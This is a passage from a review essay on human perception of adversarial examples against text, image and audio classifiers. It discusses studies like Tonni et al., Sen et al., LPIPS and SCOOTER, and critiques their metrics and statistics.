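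The workers also agreed very little. Tonni and colleagues measured disagreement on each text as the average distance of its three scores from the middle one, which is 0 if all three match and at most 1.33. The average across texts was 0.61, which they describe as a little under halfway between perfect agreement and maximal disagreement. All three workers matched on only 43 of the 315 texts. A comparison with chance is more useful. Three scores drawn at random from the study's overall mix would have an average disagreement of about 0.70, so the workers' scores were only about 13 per cent closer to each other than random ones. Three of the researchers' colleagues, all native English speakers, did no better on a sample of 75 texts, with an average of 0.65.

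### Predicting suspicion automatically

Scores that measure similarity to the original text were almost useless for predicting suspicion. Tonni and colleagues correlated eleven of them, including BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT, with readers' suspicion ratings. The strongest correlation was −0.138, for BLEURT, and BLEU's was −0.057. They conclude that suspicion is a separate dimension of quality. This makes sense, because readers who never see the original cannot judge how far a text has moved from it. Noise in the ratings must also have weakened the correlations. If the reliability of a single rating is roughly 0.13, even a perfect predictor of suspicion could reach a correlation of only about 0.36.

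They then trained models to predict the ratings directly. A BERT model given the text reached a correlation of 0.396 with the middle scores of the 315 texts. A model that used 322 numerical features, including the share of words changed, two grammar checks and a rating from GPT-4, reached 0.456. Averaging the two predictions gave 0.515. This was the best of 22 models, so the figure may be slightly too high, but it isn't far from the limit that such noisy ratings allow. The correlation varied a lot by source, from 0.50 on originals to 0.37 on TextFooler's texts and 0.15 on BAE's, which people found most suspicious. In further tests, adding a grammar checker's score brought no consistent gain.

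GPT-4 was less useful as a judge on its own. Its ratings were a better guide to whether text had been altered than to whether people found it suspicious. It gave 4 out of 5 to an original that contained the phrase "yawning with admiration", and 1 to a TextFooler sentence about a "frighteningly plaintive assembly of imagery".

A predictor with moderate accuracy can still improve an attack. Tonni and colleagues added theirs to TextFooler as a constraint that rejected any version with a predicted score above 2.5. Of 61 texts above that limit, the constrained attack produced a less suspicious version for 42, and a further filter on the predicted scores left 23. Five workers compared the two versions of each text and chose the one that seemed human. The majority preferred the constrained version for 18 of the 23, which is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.011). The average score on the five-point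 scale fell from 2.61 to 2.26.

In one of these texts, TextFooler had changed "artificial suspense" to "synthetic awaited", while the constrained attack changed it to "synthetic suspense". The test was small and covered only texts the predictor had flagged as bad, but it used new human judgements of both versions, so it is reasonable evidence that the constraint worked.

### Closeness to the original

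In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, the same researchers (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) next showed workers both the original and the altered text, with the changed words coloured, and asked them to rate the pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). TextFooler produced all the altered texts, 603 from the earlier film reviews and 1,800 from company reviews on Trustpilot, where the classifier under attack predicted the writer's gender. The average ratings were 2.94 for film reviews and 2.82 for Trustpilot reviews.

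Seeing the original did not make people agree more. Disagreement was 0.61 on the film reviews, compared with about 0.77 for random scores with the same mix. On Trustpilot it was 0.62, slightly worse than the 0.56 expected from random scores, so those ratings show no agreement beyond chance. Tonni and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.58 between closeness and suspicion on the film reviews. If different people rated closeness and suspicion, the correlation should be much lower with ratings this noisy, and they don't explain why it isn't.

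They suspected that three kinds of change look especially odd:

- Changes to names, as when "the us and china" became "the us and porcelain".
- Word forms that don't fit the sentence, as when a "technical salesperson" became a "technician salesperson".
- Foreign words, as when "bill" became "lois", French for "laws".

Only changes to names had a statistically significant effect, adding about 0.3 points to the rating. Differences between raters may explain some of this effect, because all 100 texts with changed names seem to have been in the group that three people rated, while most of the other texts were not. Ill-fitting word forms, which appeared in 598 texts, added 0.01 points. This gives some support to the idea that grammatical slips bother readers less than one might expect, although raters were judging closeness rather than suspicion. Together the three kinds of change explained less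 than 1 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

An automatic readability score, Flesch Reading Ease, was also a poor guide to how people would react. The score falls as sentences get longer and words gain syllables. It averaged 50.9 for the Trustpilot originals and 46.8 for the altered versions, so TextFooler tended to choose harder words. But one review whose score fell from 63.7 to 5.5, partly because "very cheap" became "exceedingly affordable", received a middling closeness rating of 3. Another, in which "what more can i say" became "what more can i explaining", fell only from 89.9 to 59.7 but received the worst rating, 5.

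Finally, Tonni and colleagues added constraints to TextFooler that forbade all three kinds of change. They applied these constraints to the 449 Trustpilot texts that people had rated 4 or 5, and asked workers to rate the new versions. Ratings improved for 247 texts (55 per cent). Using the better-rated version of each text, the researchers report that the average rating for the whole collection improved from 2.82 to 2.54.

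This does not show that the constraints worked. Texts selected for their bad ratings will tend to get better ones the second time, even if the texts don't change, because some of the bad ratings were due to chance. If the new scores had been random draws from the original mix, 79 per cent of the texts would have improved. And because the better version of each text was kept, the average could not get worse. A fair test would have had new workers rate the old and new versions together, as the researchers did with the suspicion constraint.

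## Small changes to images and sound: distance measures against perception

Unlike attacks on text, attacks on images and recordings can aim for a change that nobody perceives. Researchers usually limit the size of the change and treat anything below that limit as imperceptible, so what counts as imperceptible depends on how they measure size. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, looked at 32 papers and found that 27 measured the change pixel by pixel. Half of those did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the measure matched human perception. The rest gave no justification.

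### Measuring a change pixel by pixel

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright), with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one (red, green and blue). An L-p norm combines the differences *d* between two such lists into a single number:

‖*d*‖ₚ = (|*d*₁|ᵖ + |*d*₂|ᵖ + … + |*d*ₙ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Suppose a grey image of four pixels changes from (100, 100, 100, 100) to (100, 103, 100, 96). The differences are 0, 3, 0 and −4.

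| Norm | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of values changed | 3 and −4 are not zero | 2 |
| L1 | Total change | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance | √(9 + 16) | 5 |
| L3 | As L2, with more weight on large changes | ∛(27 + 64) | 4.5 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | max(3, 4) | 4 |

All of these norms compare each pixel only with the one in the same position, so small movements can produce large distances. A colour image 299 pixels square that is black on the left and white on the right is an example. If it moves one pixel to the right, only one column changes, but all 897 numbers in that column drop from 255 to 0. The L∞ distance is 255, the largest possible, and the L2 distance is 255 × √897, or about 7,640. A viewer would see the same black and white areas as before. Sen and colleagues' typical participant noticed an attack's noise on a macaw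 photograph of the same size at an L2 distance of about 1,050, a seventh of the distance for the shift.

### When people first notice a change

If a norm matches perception, changes that people only just notice should all be the same size by that norm. Sen and colleagues tested this with photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step, and stopped when the photograph first looked different from the original. They tested ten kinds of change on each photograph. Eight were artificial, such as scattered dots, boxes and patches around the animal's eyes, and two came from attacks on the Inception V3 image classifier. Of the 68 Mechanical Turk workers, 42 passed all four attention checks, in which a photograph suddenly became very noisy at step 20.

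Two changes that alter the same number of values by the same amount are the same size by every L-p norm, so if people notice one at a lower strength than the other, no value of *p* matches their perception. In the cat photograph, participants noticed changes to 288 red values at a median strength of 37 when the pixels were around the eyes, but only at 62 when they were scattered. In the panda photograph, they noticed a change to a central box at a median strength of 6, but the same kind of change to the whole photograph only at 9.5. Even at equal strength, the change to the whole photograph is larger by every L-p norm except L∞. Sen and colleagues suspect that the black and white panda made the edge of the box stand out.

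Some norms still match perception better than others. The next table compares two changes to the panda photograph at the strength where the typical participant noticed them. One is an attack that changes nearly all of the image's 268,203 values by about 4, and the other changes 288 scattered values by 31. The L1 figures are the reported medians, and the other figures are calculated from them, assuming the attack changed every value by the same amount.

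| Norm | Attack noise | Scattered dots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1,068,581 | 8,928 | 120 |
| L2 | 2,063 | 526 | 3.9 |
| L3 | 257 | 205 | 1.3 |
| L∞ | 4 | 31 | 0.13 |

L1 greatly overrates faint noise spread over the whole image, and L∞ underrates it. L3 rates the two changes almost equally. Across all kinds of change, L3 also had the smallest spread of any measure tested, though that spread was still considerable.

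The other measures included earth mover's distance, which is how much one image's collection of pixel values must change to become the other's, and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. Neither matched people's judgements. Comparing the 2,048 numbers in the last hidden layer of Inception V3 gave the worst fit. For the macaw, just-noticeable attack noise had a median distance of 13.6 on this measure and scattered red dots only 1.8. This is probably because the attack had targeted Inception V3, so its noise disturbed that network far more than people.

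Three photographs and ten mostly artificial changes are too few to establish L3 as the best norm in general. The comparison also divided each distance by the original image's distance from a black image, and a different scaling could change the ranking. The evidence that no L-p norm fits perception perfectly is much stronger, because the example of the cat's eyes is enough to show it.

A distance measure that makes a poor threshold may still rank images fairly well. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, showed 20 people an original image with up to 20 altered versions and asked them to pick the five closest. On average, a participant's picks differed from the group's by 0.73 of a choice, and picks based on L1 distance differed by 1.18. Five random picks from 20 would have differed by 3.75, so L1 did worse than a typical person but far better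 than chance. Salamati and colleagues also built an attack in which a person, rather than a metric, chooses the closest images at every step. Its longest version took 180 rounds of choices to produce one adversarial example.

### Distances inside an image network

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares two images by their effect on a neural network trained to classify photographs. Each layer of the network produces a grid, with a list of numbers at every position that records how strongly the network detects various patterns there. LPIPS treats each list as a vector and scales it to length 1, so that only the relative strengths of the patterns count. It then divides each layer's numbers by the square root of the number of positions in that layer, and takes the L2 distance between the two images' numbers over several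 layers.

Suppose a layer has four positions and the list at one of them changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Scaled to length 1, the lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. Dividing by √4, for the four positions, gives a distance of 0.14. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would give a distance of zero, because both lists scale to (0.6, 0.8).

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested LPIPS on seven attacks, each at three strengths. Mechanical Turk workers saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image for a second. They then said whether the two images were the same, giving about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Workers called only 4.1 per cent of identical pairs different.

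The correlation between LPIPS and the workers' answers was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. This figure compares the average distance for each attack with the share of its pairs that people called different, so it is weak evidence about single images. It also appears to be based on only 21 points, from seven attacks at three strengths. Some correlation is expected, since making any attack stronger tends to raise both the distance and the share of people who notice. LPIPS did predict the averages better than L2 or SSIM, so it is a reasonable tool for setting different attacks to similar levels of visibility. Anyone could use the published data to calculate the correlation across the 2,800 single pairs.

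This result is consistent with the poor performance of Inception V3 in the earlier experiment. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of the network under attack, whereas LPIPS used several layers of AlexNet, which was not the target.

Laidlaw and colleagues also built two attacks that keep the LPIPS distance below a limit. PPGD takes small steps and pulls the image back whenever it crosses the limit. LPA lets the search cross the limit at a penalty, and raises the penalty if the result is still too far away. They tested each attack on a classifier trained to resist attacks of that kind:

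| LPIPS limit | People noticed PPGD | People noticed LPA | PPGD fooled the classifier | LPA fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 14% | 47.9% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 27% | 68.6% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 91.8% | 100% |

At the same limit, people noticed LPA's changes about two to three times as often as PPGD's. PPGD's images may have stayed further inside the limit, which would explain some of the gap. The rest of the gap would mean that LPA's stronger search found changes that LPIPS underrates. The paper describes LPA's images as imperceptible at a limit of 0.5, but people reported a difference in 27 per cent of those pairs, well above the 4.1 per cent for identical pairs.

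LPIPS was more clearly useful for training. A classifier trained on attacks limited by LPIPS correctly labelled 32.5 per cent of images under all five attacks that it had not trained on, compared with 12.3 per cent for a classifier trained on L2 attacks. This suggests that an LPIPS limit covers a wider range of subtle changes than an L2 limit, even if it also allows some visible ones.

### Fooling the metric

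Because LPIPS is a neural network, attackers can fool it the same way they can fool a classifier. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 sets of three images, each with an original and two distorted versions. In every set, everyone asked had agreed on which version was closer to the original. Ghildyal and Liu then altered the closer version until the metric rated the other one as closer, changing no pixel value by more than about 4 on the scale from 0 to 255.

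| Metric | Agreed with people before the attack | Correct judgements the attack reversed |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% |
| LPIPS (VGG, another classifier) | 89.8% | 88% |
| DISTS (a learned measure of structure and texture) | 91.3% | 21% |

LPIPS agreed with people far more often than L2 did, but it was far easier to fool. Changing a single pixel reversed 82 per cent of the correct judgements by the AlexNet version of LPIPS. DISTS shows that a metric can be both accurate and fairly hard to fool. Ghildyal and Liu concluded that the changes were invisible by looking at the images themselves and measuring the pixel differences, without running a new study of viewers. Their conclusion is plausible because each pixel value could change only by a limited amount, but some of the changes may have been visible.

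These attacks made the metric score similar images as different. An attack on a classifier would exploit the opposite error, a visible change that the metric scores as small, and Ghildyal and Liu also show that their method works in reverse. As with text, a search tends to collect such errors even when it isn't designed to find them. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. The metric passes 95 per cent of invisible changes and only 5 per cent of visible ones, but 40 per cent of visible changes fool the classifier, compared with 1 per cent of invisible ones.

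| | Invisible changes | Visible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pass the metric | 9,500 | 500 |
| Pass and fool the classifier | 95 | 200 |

Although 95 per cent of all the candidates that pass are invisible, 68 per cent of the successful adversarial examples are visible. A search that follows the metric's gradient, the direction of change that lowers its score fastest, would make this worse by targeting the 500 mistakes. A low LPIPS distance for images from such a search only confirms that the search stayed within its limit.

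Checking the results with a second metric helps only partly, because metrics share some weaknesses. Ghildyal and Liu took 2,726 sets on which a pixel-moving attack had fooled the AlexNet version of LPIPS, and added noise aimed at the same metric. The resulting images also reversed 43 per cent of the correct judgements by the VGG version, 33 per cent of those by DISTS and 12 per cent of those by L2. Another option is to train the metric on attacks. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) did this for a network that rates speech quality, and cut the errors caused by new attacks by more than half. A more determined search might still find attacks that fool the metric, so the final images or recordings need new human judgements.

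### Noise in voice commands

For sound, researchers often compare the loudest point of the added noise with the loudest point of the recording, in decibels (dB):

distortion = 20 log₁₀(peak of the noise / peak of the recording)

Several papers treated distortion of −32 dB or less as acceptable, which means that the noise peaks at no more than about a fortieth of the recording's peak. But the noise can be much louder relative to the other sound in the pauses between words. If the speech peaks at 10,000, the noise at 250 and the background sound in the pauses at 500, the distortion is −32 dB for the whole clip but only −6 dB in the pauses, where no speech covers the noise.

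Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested the −32 dB standard on one-second voice commands such as "yes" and "stop". For each command, they made noise that would fool a classifier on many recordings of it. Such noise has to be louder than noise tailored to one recording, which had been inaudible in their early trials. Distortion averaged below −40 dB for every category except silence, so the noise easily met the standard. But when they measured the speech and the background separately, the noise in the background averaged above −32 dB for most clips and above −20 dB for about half. One clip on their page of sound samples, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, scores −32 dB by the usual measure and −7 dB by theirs.

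Eighteen listeners each heard 12 clips, some altered and some not. For each clip, they named the command and rated from 1 to 5 how free the clip was of artificial noise. They then did six ABX trials. In each trial, they heard the original and altered clips in either order, then heard one of them again and said which it was, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time on average.

The attack left the commands easy to understand. Listeners misidentified 13 of 216 clips, and nine of those were unaltered. But they gave ratings of 4 or 5 to only 33 per cent of altered clips, compared with 65.5 per cent of unaltered ones. Loudness made a great difference to whether they could hear the change:

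| Loudness of the original recording | Correct in ABX trials | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% | 85–99% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 78–98% |
| High | 55.6% | 38–72% |

Vadillo and Santana conclude that people cannot distinguish the altered clips from the originals when the recording is loud. The evidence is weak because it comes from 36 trials with six listeners. If listeners always answer correctly when they hear a difference and guess when they don't, a true accuracy of 72 per cent would mean they heard a difference 44 per cent of the time.

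The study shows that the −32 dB standard is unsafe, but decibels may still be useful for ranking clips. The same noise has a higher distortion score on a quiet recording than on a loud one, and listeners did find it easier to hear on the quiet one. The paper reports neither a correlation between distortion and the listeners' answers nor the distortion of the clips they heard. The published version, Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022), doubled the number of listeners to 36 and reached the same conclusion about the usual metrics.

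A more elaborate approach uses a model of hearing to hide noise under louder sounds of similar pitch. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) applied this to an attack on speech recognition designed to survive playback in a room. Listeners judged the altered audio different from the original 95 per cent of the time without the hearing model and 71 per cent with it. When they compared the two altered versions, they judged the one made with the hearing model less distorted 91 per cent of the time. The model clearly reduced audible distortion, but noise within its limits could still be heard.

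The largest of these listening studies, reported in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), concerns music. In it, 200 volunteers, 50 with a musical background, compared ten-second clips from 1,000 tracks with versions altered by six kinds of attack. At least five people rated each of the 18,000 pairs. Volunteers also heard two altered versions of the same clip and chose the one closer to the original, which tests whether a metric can rank changes to a single recording. The researchers compared existing audio metrics with the ratings and used the results to argue for a new model that follows human hearing more closely.

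## Recoloured and regenerated images: the SCOOTER study

Some attacks on images set no limit on how far a pixel may change, and are called unrestricted, the word Brown and colleagues used for their bird-or-bicycle contest. These attacks rely on large changes that look ordinary, such as turning a red umbrella blue. This is a huge change by any L-p norm, so a norm can't show whether people will overlook it. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) found that many papers on such attacks ignored image quality or relied on automatic scores, and that the few with human raters did not adequately test whether people could spot the changes. They designed a standard test and applied it to six attacks.

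### Six ways to change a photograph

Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture while keeping its brightness, and tries up to 1,000 times to fool the classifier. NCF divides the picture into regions and recolours each one with colours from a large collection of real scenes.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduced the third attack, cAdv, which uses a neural network that adds colour to black-and-white photographs. The network accepts hints, which are small patches of colour at given positions. cAdv divides the photograph into eight areas of similar colour and takes 50 hints from the areas whose colour the network predicts with the most confidence, such as a grey road. It then adjusts the hints until the coloured picture fools the classifier. An umbrella, which could be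 any colour, can change more than the road. With hints from four of the eight areas, the largest change to any pixel value averaged about 45 per cent of the full range, compared with 5 per cent for a conventional attack in the same study.

The other three attacks use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. DiffAttack edits the model's compressed version of the photograph, and preserves the layout by limiting how much the model's record of the relationships between parts of the picture changes. AdvPP generates a new image, favouring images that resemble the original and that the classifier gives a chosen wrong label. ACA searches the model's compressed space for another picture that the classifier mislabels, and the result often resembles the original only vaguely.

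### A three-part definition of success

Fazlija and colleagues start from a photograph *x* that the classifier labels correctly. An altered version *x*′ is a successful unrestricted example if it meets three conditions:

- Most people give *x*′ the same label as *x*.
- The classifier gives *x*′ a different label.
- |E[*R*(*x*′)] − E[*R*(*x*)]| ≤ Δ, where *R* is a person's rating of how real an image looks, E is the average and Δ is a tolerance, set to 0.2 in the study.

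The last condition compares altered images with the collection they came from, rather than with an ideal photograph. This study's photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection with many old, low-resolution pictures taken in odd lighting, so altered images are allowed the same faults. Because the condition uses averages, it also allows a few obvious failures. If one altered image in ten fell from "probably real" to "probably modified", a drop of two points, the average would fall by only 0.2 and the attack would still pass.

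Raters judged only how real the images looked, so the study did not check whether they would still give the images their original labels. This matters most for ACA, which tends to depict the main object abstractly. Four other classifiers labelled only 27 to 36 per cent of ACA's images correctly, compared with about 99 per cent of the originals. Fazlija and colleagues interpret this as the attack carrying over to other models. Some of the images may also no longer clearly show the object, in which case some of the labels counted as wrong were reasonable.

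### Checks and ratings

The researchers recruited people through Prolific for about 18 minutes' work at £9 an hour. Participants first took a colour-vision test with five images, four with a digit and one without, and a single mistake disqualified them. They then read an explanation of what counts as a modified image, with examples such as filters, unnatural colours and unusually sharp edges. To continue, they had to find the altered image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made these alterations by hand in a photo editor to avoid training people to recognise a particular attack.

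Six attention checks appeared among the images in the main task. Three were badly corrupted pictures that any attentive person would call modified, and three had an instruction written on them to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the six. They invited about 600 people and kept the ratings of 346.

Each participant rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images altered by one attack, shown one at a time in random order. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The unaltered images came from a set of 2,966 photographs that the researchers had cleared of watermarks, filters and other signs of editing. All six attacks targeted the same classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes.

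In an earlier plan, *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) proposed inviting 690 people per attack to give ratings on a slider from −100 to +100. The final study recruited 61 to 74 people for each of the three colour attacks, and the researchers then ran a simulation to test whether 50 would be enough. Across 50 million random groups of 50 drawn from these participants, the average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04. These figures overstate the precision of the averages, because two groups of 50 drawn from the same 61 people share most of their members. Corrected for this overlap, the standard deviation for 50 new raters would be about 0.06, still small compared with the differences the study found.

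In the same simulation, the average rating of real photographs never strayed more than 0.19 from its overall value, so the researchers rounded up to a tolerance of 0.2. The margin therefore reflects how much ratings vary between groups of raters, not evidence about how large a difference would matter to a viewer or an attacker.

### Testing for equivalence

If a study finds no statistically significant difference between the ratings of real and altered images, the images may look equally real, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and can only provide evidence against that assumption. A smaller, noisier study is therefore more likely to make an attack appear imperceptible.

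An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as some margin that matters. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. If *d* is the average rating of real images minus that of altered ones, and SE is its standard error, the researcher calculates

*t*₁ = (*d* + 0.2) / SE and *t*₂ = (0.2 − *d*) / SE

A large *t*₁ is evidence that *d* is above −0.2, and a large *t*₂ is evidence that it is below 0.2. In a big sample, both must exceed about 1.65 for significance at the 5 per cent level. This amounts to requiring the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for *d* to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Four invented studies show how the two kinds of test can differ:

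| Gap *d* | SE | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.16 to 1.16 | No | No |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.15 | No | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.94 to 1.26 | Yes | No |

The study in the top row is inconclusive, so it would be wrong to report that its images are indistinguishable from real ones. The study with a gap of 0.10 found a real difference, but one too small to matter by the chosen margin. Fazlija and colleagues calculate the gap with a statistical model that accounts for differences in how strict raters are and how hard images are to judge.

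### How far the images fell short

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. AdvPP was the most convincing attack, but its altered images averaged −0.519 and real photographs averaged 0.587, a gap of about 1.11 points.

| Attack | Real photographs | Altered images | Gap | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 0.587 | −0.519 | 1.11 | 8.1% |
| ACA | 0.715 | −1.155 | 1.87 | 42.8% |
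| SemAdv | 0.921 | −1.063 | 1.98 | 14.2% |
| DiffAttack | 1.000 | −1.386 | 2.39 | 45.2% |
| cAdv | 0.919 | −1.674 | 2.59 | 30.8% |
| NCF | 1.029 | −1.687 | 2.72 | 92.2% |

Fazlija and colleagues describe the failed equivalence tests as statistically significant evidence that people can tell the images apart. This is the error they warn against, since an attack can also fail the test because the data are too noisy, as in the top row of the invented example. Their conclusion is still correct because the gaps are five to fourteen times the margin. The reported *p*-value for the upper bound was 1.000 for every attack, so the opposite test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would have been highly significant.

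Attacks that fooled the classifier more often generally looked less real. The researchers also tested a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which is designed to fool classifiers it has no access to. It had the smallest gap, about 1.01 points, but fooled the classifier with only 108 of the 2,966 photographs. Across all seven attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and gap is 0.82. Seven attacks is a small sample, but the correlation fits the idea that fooling a classifier trained to resist small changes often takes a large, visible one.

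Convincing alterations also made people doubt genuine photographs. Real images averaged 0.92 to 1.03 in four of the six main studies, but only 0.72 alongside ACA's images and 0.59 alongside AdvPP's. Participants in these two studies also took longer, about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. Because the ratings of real images varied between studies, the gap between the real and altered images' averages is a better basis for comparing attacks than the altered images' average alone. SemAdv looks slightly better than ACA on the altered images' average, but its gap is larger.

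The participants were looking for alterations. The advertisement asked, "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and correct answers moved them up a leaderboard. People who glance at a picture online would presumably notice less. The results therefore apply more to attacks that must get past an alert inspector than to those that only need to escape casual notice.

### Why cAdv did so much better in its own study

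Bhattad and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about cAdv. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw an altered image and an unaltered one together for three seconds, then chose the more realistic one. They chose the image altered by the best version of cAdv 47.6 per cent of the time, and 47.3 per cent with the settings that Fazlija and colleagues later used. Indistinguishable images would be chosen 50 per cent of the time. In the SCOOTER study, cAdv's images averaged −1.674, close to "definitely modified". If those ratings followed a bell curve, a cAdv image would score higher than a randomly chosen real photograph only about 4 per cent of the time.

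Viewing time probably explains part of the difference. Three seconds for two images is 1.5 seconds each, whereas SCOOTER's participants had no time limit and spent about six seconds per image. Three seconds was still long enough to notice some alterations. When Bhattad and colleagues tested a conventional attack at a deliberately excessive strength, workers chose its images only 33 per cent of the time.

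Even so, 33 per cent is high for heavily damaged images, so many workers may not have been looking carefully. If every attentive worker rejected these images and everyone else guessed, two-thirds of the choices would have been guesses. With the same correction for guessing, attentive workers would have detected the alterations made by cAdv, at the settings used in SCOOTER, about 16 per cent of the time. Careless answers hid some of cAdv's faults, but they can't explain all of the difference from SCOOTER.

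The 200 altered images appeared in 600 different pairs, so most comparisons were probably between different scenes. Alterations should be easier to find when each altered image appears beside its own original. Workers also seem to have preferred some subjects to others. They chose cAdv's pictures of mergansers, a kind of duck, 65 per cent of the time and its pictures of photocopiers 30 per cent of the time. Choices based on the subject give no information about the alteration and pull the overall result towards 50 per cent.

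The studies also screened participants differently. Bhattad and colleagues discarded workers who finished in under 30 seconds but report no colour-vision test, although cAdv works entirely through colour. Loosening SCOOTER's comprehension check to include seven people who had found only four of the six altered images changed cAdv's average little, from −1.674 to −1.650. This doesn't show what would happen with no screening, or without telling participants to treat unnatural colours as a sign of modification.

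The images were probably also different. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. Fazlija and colleagues used the hardened version and chose photographs that it classified correctly with high confidence, so cAdv had to make larger changes and still succeeded only 30.8 per cent of the time. They report that cAdv's colour patches were less pronounced in the original paper's sample images, and suggest that the hardened classifier and selective choice of samples could explain the difference.

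SCOOTER's harder target and more careful raters together seem the most likely explanation for the different results, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say how much each contributed. Running SCOOTER on cAdv images made for an ordinary classifier would separate their effects. The original result is weak evidence that cAdv's images look real, while the SCOOTER result shows that they look altered when the target is a hardened classifier.

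### Scores for whole collections of images

Designers of unrestricted attacks often report Fréchet distance, a score that compares two collections of images. A neural network first turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. For each collection, the score uses the average of every feature (the list μ) and a table of how the features vary together (the covariance matrix Σ):

distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

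Tr is the sum of the numbers on a table's diagonal. For a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the averages are 5 and 7 and the standard deviations are 2 and 3, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. Two identical collections have a distance of zero.

How well the distance matches human judgement depends heavily on the network used to compute it. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, had over 1,000 people judge whether images were real or came from one of 41 generators. On the three more complex image collections, the usual distance, based on the Inception network, did not correlate strongly with how often people were fooled. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without human labels, largely solved the problem. Fazlija and colleagues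 therefore used DINOv2 and Stein's code.

SCOOTER combined eight metrics into one score by ranking the six attacks on each metric and giving five points to the best and none to the worst. NCF came first with 31 points, although people found it the least convincing. The next table lists the attacks from most to least convincing, based on the average rating of their altered images. The image counts follow from the success rates.

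| Attack | Altered images | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Kernel distance (lower is better) | TOPIQ (higher is better) | Combined points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 240 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 0.359 | 17 |
| SemAdv | 420 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 0.458 | 21 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 0.278 | 11 |
| DiffAttack | 1,340 | 696 | 0.408 | 0.391 | 21 |
| cAdv | 910 | 548 | 0.074 | 0.299 | 19 |
| NCF | 2,740 | 147 | 0.067 | 0.346 | 31 |

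Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in exactly the opposite order to human raters. Fazlija and colleagues treat this as a failure of the metric to capture what people see, but the number of images could also explain it.

### The effect of sample size

Small samples inflate Fréchet distance. Two random samples from the same collection will have slightly different averages, and because the formula squares the differences, they add up instead of cancelling out. Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that the error is roughly proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of generated images, and that its size also depends on the generator. Stein and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using 50,000 images from every generator. In the SCOOTER comparison, NCF had more than eleven times as many images as AdvPP. Fazlija and colleagues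 say they used all available images and report no correction for the difference in sample size.

The published figures suggest that sample size matters a lot, since the correlation between Fréchet distance and 1/*N* across the six attacks is 0.95. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that the error from a limited sample grows, in the worst case, with the square of the number of features. In their tests with DINOv2, the standard calculation from 50,000 images was off by about 7 points. If the error scaled with 1/*N*, it would be about 1,450 points for AdvPP and 130 for NCF, which is most of each attack's reported distance. These estimates are crude, because the 1/*N* rule becomes unreliable when there are fewer images than features, as there were for AdvPP.

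For the same reason, the usual correction may not work well here. That correction, from Chong and Forsyth, is to calculate the distance for several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite sample. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) tried this with samples of 150 images and 2,048 features, and recovered only 36 per cent of the gap between the small-sample and full-sample values. Because the images are public, anyone could run a simpler check by calculating the distance for equal-sized random samples from each attack and from unaltered photographs. The unaltered samples would give the score for an attack that changed nothing.

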